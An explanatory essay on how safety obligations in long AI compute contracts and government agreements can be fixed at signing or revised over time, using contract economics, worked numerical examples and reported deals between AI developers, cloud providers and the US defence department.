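# Closed and evolving safety commitments in long-term AI compute and government agreements

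## What do these agreements promise, and what makes a safety term closed or evolving?

Developers of large AI models rent computing capacity on contracts of up to ten years and sell to governments under multi-year agreements, but a new model may replace the one on sale within months. Some of these agreements contain safety obligations, which are promises about what a customer may do with a model, who may receive it, or when one side may withdraw it. For most of an agreement's term, these promises apply to models that did not exist when the parties signed.

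A closed term is an obligation whose content the parties settle at signing and can change only by formal amendment. An evolving commitment is an obligation whose content at least one party expects to revise while the agreement runs. The distinction does not depend on the agreement's length, so a ten-year contract can consist mostly of evolving commitments.

### Two families of agreement

In a compute agreement, a developer buys years of computing capacity from a cloud provider, which rents out data centres and the chips inside them. The largest of these contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036 and owes the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon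 also owns shares in Anthropic, lends it money, sells Claude to its cloud customers and competes with it. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar relationship with Microsoft. Under terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and kept rights to use its models (OpenAI, 2025). Those rights are probably why this agreement has more visible safety terms than a plain purchase of computing capacity would.

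In a government agreement, a state buys the use of AI models or gets access to them so that its own experts can test them. The best-documented cases involve the US defence department (here the Pentagon, but the Department of War in some sources). *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million. The deal was an other transaction agreement, a type of US government agreement outside the standard procurement rules. Standard federal contracts come with default clauses and a disputes procedure, but the parties to an other transaction agreement largely negotiate their own remedies, and the only disputes procedure is the one they include.

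The government also has powers that no private buyer has, such as ending a standard contract for its own convenience, and it writes some of the rules that the contract refers to. It may get a model through another company's product, as when it uses Claude on classified networks through a system run by the contractor Palantir. The limits on use may then be in a commercial agreement between the model's developer and the contractor, to which the government is not a party.

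### The kinds of safety term

Five kinds of term recur, or at least have public examples:

- Limits on use. In March 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording under which OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The text appears in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).
- Conditions on release or transfer. The October 2025 terms with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria".
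- Access for evaluators. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, access to its internal tools, subject to redaction of specified confidential information, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports. This arrangement belongs to neither family, but a compute or government agreement could contain the same promise.
- Rights to suspend or withdraw. OpenAI's position is that it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the government violated the terms.
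- Technical safeguards that the developer runs. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, behind what it calls a "safety stack", which includes classifiers: programs that screen the use of the model for forbidden purposes.

These kinds differ a good deal in how anyone would prove a breach. An obligation is verifiable if a party can prove to a court or arbitrator, and not just know privately, whether the other side kept it. A ban on "intentional" surveillance is hard to verify. Tillipman notes that the word can make compliance depend on how officials characterise a use, whatever its effect, and evidence from a classified network would be hard to bring into the open. A right to terminate has a different weakness, since the conduct has already happened by the time a developer uses it. A classifier can block a request as it arrives, which is why Tillipman thinks the safety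 stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal, while doubting that the Pentagon considers itself bound to tolerate it.

### Three questions and a five-step scale

How closed or evolving a safety term is depends on who may change it, by what procedure, and what applies if the parties disagree. The rule for disagreements can reverse the effect of the other two. Suppose a developer and a customer agree to review a limit on use every year. If the old limit stands until both sign a new one, each side can veto changes and the limit is nearly closed. If the limit lapses when the review fails, the side that dislikes it can end it by refusing every proposal.

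| Step | Who may change it | By what procedure | What applies if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed term | Both parties together | Formal amendment | The text as signed |
| 2. Term tied to changing law | Whoever makes the law or policy | Legislation, regulation or a new directive | The current law, as the acting party reads it until a court rules |
| 3. Term with a joint review procedure | Both parties | A review at set times or after set events | Whatever the contract provides: the old text, an arbitrator's decision, a right to leave |
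| 4. Policy one side may rewrite | The side that owns the policy | Its internal process, perhaps with notice | The new version |
| 5. Unwritten understanding | Either party, by acting differently | None | Nothing that a court would enforce |

Whether a term belongs on step 1 or step 2 can depend on a date. OpenAI's Pentagon contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons as "dtd 25 January 2023". This is a static reference, which points to the version of a rule in force at signing, so it belongs on step 1. A dynamic reference points to a law or policy as it stands when the contract is performed. An "any lawful use" clause, worded in some texts as "all lawful purposes", lets a government customer use an AI system for every purpose the law allows. The reference to law is normally dynamic, so the contract loosens if the law does. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth,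 told the Pentagon to put such clauses into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

A dynamic reference is fairly neutral between a developer and a cloud provider, because neither makes the law, but it is less neutral between a developer and a government. The Pentagon issues its own directives and is usually the first to interpret them, and sometimes the only one to do so when the AI is used, so a term on step 2 can work much like one on step 4. This is essentially Tillipman's objection to OpenAI's approach. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", which would make those limits closed.

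Good examples of step 3 are hard to find. The Pentagon plans a working group with AI developers and cloud providers, which OpenAI expects to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue", but OpenAI doesn't describe the group as having any power to alter a term. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft looks closer because it included an independent expert panel. The panel's job was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the two companies defined roughly as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But a panel like that decides whether the condition in a closed term has been met, without revising the term.

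Step 4 is more common. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it can tighten or loosen a classifier without asking the Pentagon. Usage policies can work the same way. An agreement that Anthropic offers to schools requires them to comply with its Usage Policy, a separate document. If Anthropic may rewrite the policy and the agreement covers each new version, the schools' obligations can change without an amendment.

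A possible case of step 5 is Elon Musk's statement on X that his company SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the press release. If the contract lacks one too, the remark was a warning about how SpaceX might behave. If the contract has one and Musk himself judges harm, as the software developer Willison presumed he would, the term would move to step 4.

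The wording of a term does not always settle whether it is closed or evolving. The October 2025 terms extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The parties agreed on that phrase at signing but left its meaning largely open. The announcement does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If a court decides, the term is closed but vague, whereas if OpenAI decides, it is effectively a one-sided policy.

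A term's place on the scale also doesn't indicate how strict it is. Permission to use a model for anything that was lawful in 2026 would be closed but very loose. Revision can also tighten a limit, as happened when OpenAI and the Pentagon added the surveillance wording a few days after announcing their deal.

### Revision by consent and revision by one side

People who argue about "flexible" safety commitments often have different kinds of revision in mind. Defenders tend to picture two parties agreeing on better terms after they learn something, while critics picture a company or a ministry dropping a promise without the other side's consent once it becomes burdensome.

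The parties to an agreement can revise any closed term by consent, whatever the original text says. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a deal in October 2025 and an amendment to it six months later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the new version removed the "AGI clause", under which Microsoft's rights depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Both companies made concessions that they could have refused. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

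However, a party's consent can be more or less free, so a rule that both parties must sign every change protects a party only as far as it can bear the consequences of refusing. Once a party has invested in the relationship, the other side can use its dependence to extract better terms, which is called hold-up. How well the party can resist depends on its fallback, meaning what it is left with if the agreement ends or the talks fail. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up two limits on use, the company was free to refuse and did, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk.

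### The case for each answer

The argument for closed terms is mainly about timing. A developer or a customer can insist on a safety term most easily before signing, while the other side still wants the deal. Afterwards the two come to depend on each other, and they negotiate any later changes under that dependence. A revisable commitment will also come up for revision at the worst moment, when keeping it has begun to cost money or delay an operation. A closed term at least puts the burden on whoever wants to change it. It gives a court something to enforce, and if the text is public, employees and legislators can compare it with what the parties do. But someone has to foresee the danger well enough to write it down in verifiable words.

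Defenders of evolving commitments doubt that anyone can foresee every situation a safety term must cover. Every agreement discussed here is an incomplete contract, meaning it lacks instructions for some situations that may arise, and fast-changing technology makes the gaps worse. The October 2025 terms set compute thresholds for any models Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models "today". A threshold based on current technology may be a poor measure of danger five years later, and a closed list of forbidden uses can omit new hazards while holding back better safeguards. On this view, the parties should rely on a relational contract. Economists use that term for an understanding that both sides keep because they value the future relationship; lawyers use it for a long-term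 contract governed partly by norms such as cooperation and flexibility. Such an understanding can cover matters that no court could verify, but it works only while both sides expect to gain from continuing.

### What the public can see

Most of these contracts are unpublished, and the published parts have large gaps. OpenAI chose which extracts of its Pentagon agreement to release, and it released them while defending the deal against critics. Tillipman points out that it disclosed neither the full text nor the type of contract, and without the type outsiders cannot tell what remedies exist. The Microsoft–OpenAI terms are public mainly as bullet points. The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April does not mention the AGI clause or the expert panel. The news that the clause is gone comes from press reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and it is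 unclear from the announcement whether the guardrails for post-AGI models survive.

Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed more, though mostly about money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, goes through the 33 exhibits and lists financing agreements and a chip lease, but no cloud-service agreement. Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial contracts under a rule that lets companies withhold confidential information they consider immaterial to investors. Its minimum commitment to Google also changed between versions of the filing, from $111.1 billion in the confidential prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* in late September 2026, to $114.5 billion in the public filing of October 26, to $121.3 billion in the amended version covered a week later by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's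 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Because such filings exist to inform investors, they are more likely to disclose a minimum payment than a safety clause, so the absence of a safety clause from the public record is weak evidence that the contract lacks one.

Accounts of the same contract can also differ. Under the terms in SpaceX's own filing, Anthropic pays through May 2029 and either party can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk called it a "180 day lease", according to Gizmodo. IBTimes UK describes an initial period of three months followed by the 90 days' notice, which fits both accounts. Euronews (2026) reported that it was unconfirmed whether the contract includes the right to reclaim the capacity over harm to humanity. Since SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice anyway,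 such a right would matter mainly if it allowed the company to act faster.

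## Why not write the safety obligations down once and for all?

Settling every obligation before signing works badly for a ten-year agreement, mainly because people cannot foresee enough, drafting is expensive, and some of what matters is impossible to prove. The two parties would have to list the situations that might arise, write down what each side must do in each one, and leave a court to enforce the list. Reynolds (1989), in *Relational Contract*, calls this the classical approach to contract law. It suits a one-off sale in which neither side has invested in dealing with the other.

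### Why long contracts have gaps

The economist Oliver Williamson attributed the failure of foresight to "bounded rationality", meaning that people try to act rationally but only partly succeed. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2023) give the recent example of Covid-19, which many firms' contracts did not provide for. A safety term has the same problem with any dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen in an AI model.

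Parties may also leave out events they can foresee. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) argues that a more complete contract leaves less room for opportunism after signing but takes more work to design. A clause on what to do if someone steals a model might take lawyers and engineers weeks to write, and the theft may never happen.

The problem of proof is probably the most serious one for safety. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, distinguish performance within the letter of a contract from performance within its spirit. A court can enforce only the former. If a caterer agrees to supply a wedding, a judge can establish whether the guests got food, but not whether the cake was good. Similarly, a court could count the weeks a developer spent testing a model, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the testers had looked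 hard for danger, even if both parties knew they hadn't.

Economists have designed procedures to turn such shared knowledge into proof. In one version, each side reports what it saw, and both are penalized if the reports differ. Frydlinger and Hart note that these procedures don't appear in practice. The expert panel in the October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI was a simpler attempt to solve the same problem.

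The central idea of a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started in 1986 is that whoever controls an asset decides what happens to it when the contract doesn't cover it. A cloud provider controls the data centre, a developer usually controls its classifiers, and a government controls its classified network. So when a safety term leaves a question open, it rarely stays open for long, because the party that runs the relevant system can settle it by acting.

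### Hold-up and the argument for closing early

The parties fill these gaps after signing, when their positions have changed. In Hart and Moore's wedding example, the host can choose among many caterers six months ahead, and the caterers can choose among many weddings. A week before the wedding, neither side can easily find a replacement. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation", and it makes hold-up possible.

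Hold-up does harm partly because people anticipate it. Suppose a developer can spend 60 adapting its models to one provider's chips, which would create 100 of value, but only with that provider. If the two expect to negotiate afterwards and split the 100 equally, the developer would get back 50 and lose 10. It therefore doesn't do the work, even though the two would have gained 40 together. Fixing the price before the developer spends anything can prevent this.

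The stronger side may ask for a weaker safety term instead of money. For example, a developer might need to recruit and vet a team to monitor how a customer uses its model. It has less reason to do so if it expects the customer to demand an end to the monitoring once the developer relies on the revenue. A closed right to monitor, agreed while both sides could still walk away, makes the team a safer investment. This is the main economic argument for closing safety terms early, and it applies even if the wording is imperfect.

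But a closed term does not remove the danger entirely. In *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, Hart (2009) finds that fixed-price contracts work well in normal times because the parties have nothing to argue about. When value or cost is unusually high or low, one party departs from the contract and holds up the other, and cooperation suffers. If safety terms behave similarly, they will come under most pressure in a war or a commercial crisis, which may also be when they matter most. Hart finds that tying a contract's terms to an outside measure, or allocating assets differently, can weaken the incentive for hold-up.

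### How a closed compute threshold ages

Suppose a contract obliges a developer to test every model it trains with more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. The number of operations is a stand-in for capability, and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve. A permanently fixed threshold may therefore become a poor measure of capability, even though it is precise and an auditor could check it from the developer's records.

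If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs 10^26 / g^t after t years. If g is 3, the same capability needs about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, one twenty-seventh of the 10^26 threshold. The developer could then train an equally capable model without being required to test it.

The threefold rate is an assumption. Any estimate depends on which capability one measures and on whether better training data count as a gain in efficiency, and the choice makes a large difference to the contract:

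| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 |

After three years, the results at the twofold and fivefold rates differ by a factor of almost 16. But even at the twofold rate, the threshold misses equally capable models within a year.

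The threshold can also become too strict. If computing gets cheaper, models that nobody considers dangerous may pass 10^26 operations, and the contract will then require tests that have little point.

The parties could write a falling compute threshold into the contract, for instance by dividing it by three each year. This would still be a closed term, but they would have to guess the rate in advance. If the true gain were fivefold a year, the threshold would be 4.6 times too high after three years, and if it were twofold, 3.4 times too low. Naming a capability instead of a quantity of compute avoids this guess but brings back the problem of proof, since someone has to measure the capability and the other side has to accept the result.

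### Why open terms cause resentment

So far the case for leaving terms open looks strong if the parties can agree on sensible changes later, but Hart and Moore's theory gives a reason for doubt even when both sides are honest. They suggest that a contract sets what each party feels entitled to. If it permits several outcomes, each party tends to feel entitled to the one that suits it best. A party that gets less feels cheated and responds by "shading", or cutting back on cooperation that no court can enforce. A caterer, for example, might use cheaper ingredients or refuse to discuss a last-minute worry.

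In their equations, a party's disappointment is the gap between the best outcome the contract permitted for it and the outcome it got. Each unit of disappointment leads that party to impose a loss of θ on the other, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The final payoffs are

U_B = u_B − θa_S and U_S = u_S − θa_B,

where u is what the buyer B or the seller S gets from the deal before any shading, and a is that party's disappointment.

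Suppose a part is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to make. If the contract leaves the price open, the buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. If they settle on a price p, the buyer is disappointed by p and the seller by 100 − p. The total is always 100, so the pair loses 100θ. Paying the seller more only shifts disappointment to the buyer. Fixing the price at signing avoids the whole loss.

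Fixing the price becomes a problem when the parties don't know what the part will be worth or cost. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, the part may be worth 9 and cost 0, or be worth 20 and cost 10. No single price keeps both sides from losing money in both cases, but a range from 9 to 10 does. If the part turns out to be worth 20 and cost 0, the parties quarrel over where in that range to set the price, but only 1 is at stake. So the theory favours a range no wider than the uncertainty requires.

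Hart and Moore think the parties can agree informally how they will choose within the range if the choice depends on an event both sides can see, like rain at the wedding. They are more doubtful when the event is a matter of judgment, because each party can persuade itself that the facts favour its side. A commitment to test for longer if the model seems unusually dangerous depends on that kind of judgment.

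The theory also suggests which terms to close. Hart and Moore expect parties to fix the terms on which their interests conflict most, such as price, and to leave more freedom where the conflict is milder. An employment contract, for example, often fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the task. By analogy, a developer and a customer might close the minimum length of a testing period and who pays for the delay, but leave the test methods open. They might get some of the benefit without a binding contract, since Hart and Moore say that much of their analysis also holds for nonbinding agreements.

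### A testing period, closed or open

A stylised case shows how the two drawbacks compare. A developer and a customer must agree how long to test each new model before the customer may use it. They can fix the period at 4 weeks or leave it open between 2 and 12 weeks. The right period will turn out to be 10 weeks with probability q and 4 weeks otherwise. Each week of testing above or below the right period counts as a loss of 1.

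If the period is left open, the customer feels entitled to 2 weeks and the developer to 12, so wherever they settle between the two, their disappointments add up to 10 weeks. If each week of disappointment causes a loss of 0.3 through resentment, the open term loses 3 even when the parties choose the right period. The closed term loses nothing if 4 weeks is right and 6 if 10 weeks is right, so its expected loss is 6q, where q is the probability that 10 weeks is right. The closed term therefore has the lower expected loss when q is below one half.

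That result depends a good deal on the options compared:

| Term | Loss if 4 weeks is right | Loss if 10 weeks is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed at 4 weeks | 0 | 6 | 6q |
| Closed at 10 weeks | 6 | 0 | 6(1 − q) |
| Open, 2 to 12 weeks, right period chosen | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open, 4 to 10 weeks, right period chosen | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Open, 2 to 12 weeks, customer always gets 2 | 5 | 11 | 5 + 6q |

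If q is above one half, the parties can close the period at 10 weeks instead of 4. The better of the two closed terms never loses more than 3, so the wide range is never the best choice. The narrower range does better than both closed terms when q is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is when the parties are really unsure. An open term is therefore worth using only if its range is fairly narrow.

The bottom row adds hold-up, meaning that the customer can always push the period down to 2 weeks. The open term then costs 5 more than closing at 4 weeks whatever q is, so even great uncertainty about the right period doesn't justify leaving the term open. The case for an open term therefore depends at least as much on who will choose the period within the range as on how fast the technology changes.

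### What happened in the laboratory

Hart and Moore described their assumptions about behaviour as strong and said that no single experiment supported them. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) then tested them in *Contracts as Reference Points* with 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer chose either a rigid contract with a fixed price or a flexible one with a price range from which the buyer would pick later. Sellers competed for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The top of the range was 140.

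The participants learned the seller's cost only after this. It was 20 with 80 percent probability and 80 otherwise. The rigid contract's price was too low to cover a cost of 80, so in that case no trade took place under it and each side received 10. After a trade, the seller could deliver normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. If sellers cared only about money, they would never choose low quality, which cost them an extra 5, and buyers should always have preferred the flexible contract.

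Buyers chose the rigid contract half the time. When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94 percent of rigid contracts but only 75 percent of flexible ones, even though buyers paid more under the flexible ones (51.1 on average, against 40.7). Buyers earned an average of 77.9 points from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones, including the rounds without trade.

This is decent evidence that open terms cause resentment, but much weaker evidence that closed terms are better overall. Sellers earned about 18 points under rigid contracts and 27 under flexible ones, but buyers and sellers together earned about 96 either way, so the rigid contract mostly moved money from sellers to buyers. Fehr and colleagues also point out that other parameters, such as a higher chance of high costs, could easily reverse which contract paid buyers more. Many sellers also showed no sign of resentment,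 since 27 of the 68 in the main version never delivered low quality under either contract.

In one variation useful for drafting, the experimenters cut the top of the price range from 140 to 95, the lowest price at which high-cost trade could happen. Normal quality in high-cost rounds rose from 70 to 95 percent, even though the average price fell slightly. This supports the idea that a narrow range can keep most of the flexibility while causing less bad feeling.

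In the other variation, a random device set prices instead of the auction, drawing from the same distribution. The share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent, and buyers no longer earned significantly more from them. Sellers seem to have accepted a low fixed price largely because competition had produced it. A developer choosing among several cloud providers is closer to a competitive market than one facing the Pentagon, which has no real substitute as a buyer for US military use. A closed term that one side dictated may therefore cause nearly as much resentment as an open one.

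The experiment did not let participants make informal agreements about how the buyer would choose a price, or renegotiate when a rigid contract prevented a profitable trade. Both are normal in business, and in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder themselves describe the neglect of such features as a weakness of the existing studies. This weakness is large for AI agreements, because both sides will almost certainly reopen negotiations if a closed term blocks a valuable deal.

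### What the Air Force did with engines

Evidence from real contracts points to a different consideration, how far the parties trust each other. Reynolds spent 81 days at a US Air Force installation reading the contracts for one type of aircraft engine. He took 44 purchases or options to purchase from 13 contracts with two manufacturers, covering 1970 to 1987. He then ranked their pricing terms by how firmly they settled the price at signing. The terms ranged from a firm fixed price to provisional targets for cost and profit, which the parties would renegotiate as they learned what production cost.

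Reynolds compared this ranking with the time until delivery, the number of engineering changes (his measure of technological uncertainty) and the history of litigation by the manufacturer and its parent company (his measure of reputation). Contracts were looser when delivery was further away or the technology was less certain, and tighter when the manufacturer had a worse reputation. Reynolds and Keith Crocker, who had supervised this work, later tested similar ideas with data on Air Force engine contracts. They concluded that the parties chose a degree of completeness that kept the economic costs of their exchange low.

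In long AI agreements, the technology is uncertain and performance may be years away, which favours loose terms, but some of the parties distrust each other, which favours tight ones. The engine study can't settle which should prevail, because it covers only two manufacturers and one kind of product. It also measures how firmly the parties fixed a price, so it provides little evidence about duties such as testing.

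The Air Force also benefited from the disputes procedure in standard federal contracts. According to Reynolds, this procedure keeps disputes separate from performance, so a manufacturer could continue delivering engines while the two sides argued about money. Leaving a term open is riskier under an other transaction agreement that lacks such a procedure.

### What does not carry over to safety terms

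Nearly all of this research counts only the costs to the two parties, but if a customer deploys a dangerous model after too little testing, much of the harm may fall on other people. In the testing example, suppose society loses 5 instead of 1 for each missing week. Closing the period at 4 weeks then leads to a loss of 30q, which is better than the wide open range only if q is below 0.1. But the parties may still choose as if the loss per week were 1 or less, because they don't bear the rest. Whether closed or open, terms that are efficient for the parties can therefore be much too lax for everyone else.

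Hart and Moore also assume that both parties learn the same facts after signing. But a developer usually knows more about its model than a customer does, and a military customer knows more about its own use of the model. Open terms are harder to operate as a result, because each side must rely on the other's account of why a change is necessary. This imbalance doesn't clearly favour closed terms, since the better-informed side can also exploit gaps in their wording.

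It is uncertain whether companies and ministries resent things as students do. Hart and Moore say that shading can stand for other costs of flexibility, such as haggling, which surely exist in large organisations. But a developer that shades on safety work does a different kind of damage from a caterer who skimps on a cake. Its staff could test for the full 4 weeks, as the contract requires, but look less carefully. Fixing the length of the test can prevent this only by giving the developer less to resent.

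Rigid safety terms also fail less visibly than rigid prices. In the Zurich experiment, when a rigid price didn't fit the circumstances, trade stopped and both sides knew it at once. An outdated safety term usually doesn't stop anything. If a contract set the testing threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer whose new model needed only 4 × 10^24 could release it without a test and still comply fully.

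## What keeps a promise that no court will enforce?

When an outdated threshold exempts a new model from testing, a developer that tests it anyway must have a reason other than fear of a lawsuit. Firms often keep promises that no court would enforce, usually because they expect to need the other party again. Such a promise is about as strong as that expectation, which can change quickly in AI.

### How Wisconsin firms settled disputes

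Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He wanted to know when manufacturers planned carefully for contingencies and relied on legal sanctions. Manufacturers and their customers usually agreed on the product and the price, but often on little else. A packaging maker checked a sample of its 1953 orders and found that in 75 percent of them it had failed either to agree on terms with the customer or to form a binding contract.

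Managers also paid little attention to the legal rights they did have. If a buyer cancelled an order, the law entitled the seller to its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel as long as they paid the seller's major expenses, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept this. One who worked for a paper manufacturer said, "You can't ask a man to eat paper." Only five of 12 purchasing agents had been in a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had been through a trial.

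A supplier that let a customer down could suffer even if the customer never sued. It could lose repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers. Its own salesmen, some of whom had dealt with the same buyer for 25 years, pressured the factory because they had to face the angry customer.

These sanctions worked partly because the goods were easy to judge. A buyer could usually test a part against its specification, and could order from two suppliers so that one failure wouldn't stop the assembly line. An AI model's safety is much more a matter of judgment, and a failure may do harm that no second supplier can repair. Macaulay found that firms tended to use detailed contracts when the work was long and complex or a default could do great damage. He expected airlines, for example, to want enforceable promises from aircraft manufacturers. So his study is poor support for leaving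 severe risks to goodwill. He also warned that the choice of companies might have biased his results considerably.

Macaulay found that managers could use written contract terms to influence decisions inside their own company, a use that has little to do with courts. A sales manager could put a point into a contract to stop subordinates from conceding it later, or to win an argument with the finance department, because the company now owed it to a customer. A developer's safety staff could similarly cite a written testing period to colleagues who want an earlier release.

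The contract disputes that did reach the appeal courts often came from dealers whose franchises a manufacturer had ended. These dealers had no future business with the manufacturer to protect by staying out of court.

### Macneil's norms and the economists' model

The legal scholar Ian Macneil placed contracts on a scale from discrete to relational. Buying petrol at a motorway service station is close to the discrete end, because the driver and the seller have almost no relationship beyond the sale. Relational contracts arise in continuing relationships. Whitford (1985) explains in *Ian Macneil's Contribution to Contracts Scholarship* that the parties to these contracts rarely settle all the important terms at once. They agree to more as they learn more, and may do much of the work while they are still negotiating. A ten-year compute agreement is probably closer to the relational end, although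 its minimum payments are close to the discrete end.

Macneil listed ten norms common to contracts, of which flexibility, reciprocity and solidarity matter most for evolving commitments. Flexibility means the parties adjust their terms when circumstances change. Reciprocity means each side gets something in return for what it gives, though not necessarily at once or in equal measure. Solidarity means both try to preserve the relationship. A cloud provider shows flexibility when it lets a developer postpone a training run after a safety incident, and the developer might reciprocate by accepting a late delivery of chips.

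Whitford thinks most scholars accepted Macneil's account of gradual agreement but ignored his claim that the parties want more than wealth. A business relationship can be part of a person's identity, and ending a supply contract can end friendships between employees of the two companies. If Macneil is right, people may keep a promise for a while after it stops being profitable.

But good relations between the parties don't necessarily help anyone else. *Essays on the Nature of Contract* (Macneil, 1979) gives the example of a hunter and a potato farmer who both gain by exchanging meat for potatoes, while the rest of society may lose if the hunting makes game scarce. Similarly, a developer and a government could use an excellent relationship to agree on less testing. According to Whitford, Macneil favoured greater reliance on administrative agencies, partly because they can take account of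 other people's interests.

In economists' models of relational contracts, such as those of Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) and Levin (2003), the parties can be entirely selfish. Frydlinger and Hart explain that the parties cooperate because opportunism by one of them would end the cooperation. Macneil's norms describe how good partners behave, whereas economists use these models to work out when a bad partner would benefit from behaving the same way. For safety promises, it is more cautious to start with these models than with Macneil's norms.

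### When a selfish party keeps its word

Suppose a party can gain g once by breaking a promise. The other side then stops cooperating for good, so from the next period on the party gets only its fallback. Let s be how much more than that fallback the relationship gives the party each period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the party puts on the next period compared with this one. If a period is a year and δ is 0.95, 100 next year counts as much as 95 now.

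By breaking the promise, the party loses s in the next period, which is worth δs today. It loses s again in the period after that, which is worth δ²s, and so on. If V is the total, then V = δs + δV, because the loss looks the same again one period later. Solving for V gives

V = δ/(1 − δ) × s.

The party therefore keeps its word if

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × s.

With g = 50, s = 5 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19 × 5 = 95, so the promise holds easily. If the party values the future slightly less, with δ = 0.90, the right-hand side falls to 9 × 5 = 45 and the promise fails. It also fails at δ = 0.95 if a better fallback cuts s to 2, because 19 × 2 is 38.

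The weight δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will continue. Suppose a party gives next year's gains a weight of 0.95 for impatience alone and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the future is worth only about 29.

The formula assumes a relationship with no fixed end. If ten years remain and neither side expects a renewal, the future is worth at most about 38 even at δ = 0.95, so the promise fails from the start. Even a higher value wouldn't save it, because a selfish party will break its promise in the last year, when nothing follows. Both sides can predict this, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. In a ten-year contract, promises that no court will enforce therefore depend heavily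 on the prospect of renewal.

The formula also assumes that the other side will notice a breach. The main advantage of relational contracts is that the other side doesn't have to prove the breach in court, but it still has to discover it. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected loss in the first example falls from 95 to 47.5, which is less than the gain from breaking the promise. The chance may be even lower if a developer quietly skips a test, or if a forbidden use takes place on a classified network. Outside evaluators with good access can therefore strengthen an unwritten promise even if they can't enforce it.

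### A decisive lead, a change of government and a new supplier

Some events that are quite likely in AI could break the condition. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to illustrate this:

| Situation | g | s | δ | Value of the future | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 5 | 0.95 | 95 | Yes |
| A developer expects a decisive lead | 120 | 5 | 0.95 | 95 | No |
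| Each year brings a 25 percent chance that new officials drop the understanding | 50 | 5 | 0.71 | 12 | No |
| A new supplier improves the fallback | 50 | 2 | 0.95 | 38 | No |

A developer that expects a decisive lead over its rivals may gain much more than usual by releasing a model early. It may also expect to need its current partners less, which would lower s. But a developer that is already comfortably ahead loses little by testing for another month, so g may fall. The dangerous case is a lead that will become permanent only if the developer moves first, because no partner could later take away what it had gained.

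A government's unwritten promise is often the promise of particular officials, and their successors may not value it. A developer that expects the next government to ignore the promise has less reason to keep its own promises now, so cooperation can weaken well before anyone leaves office.

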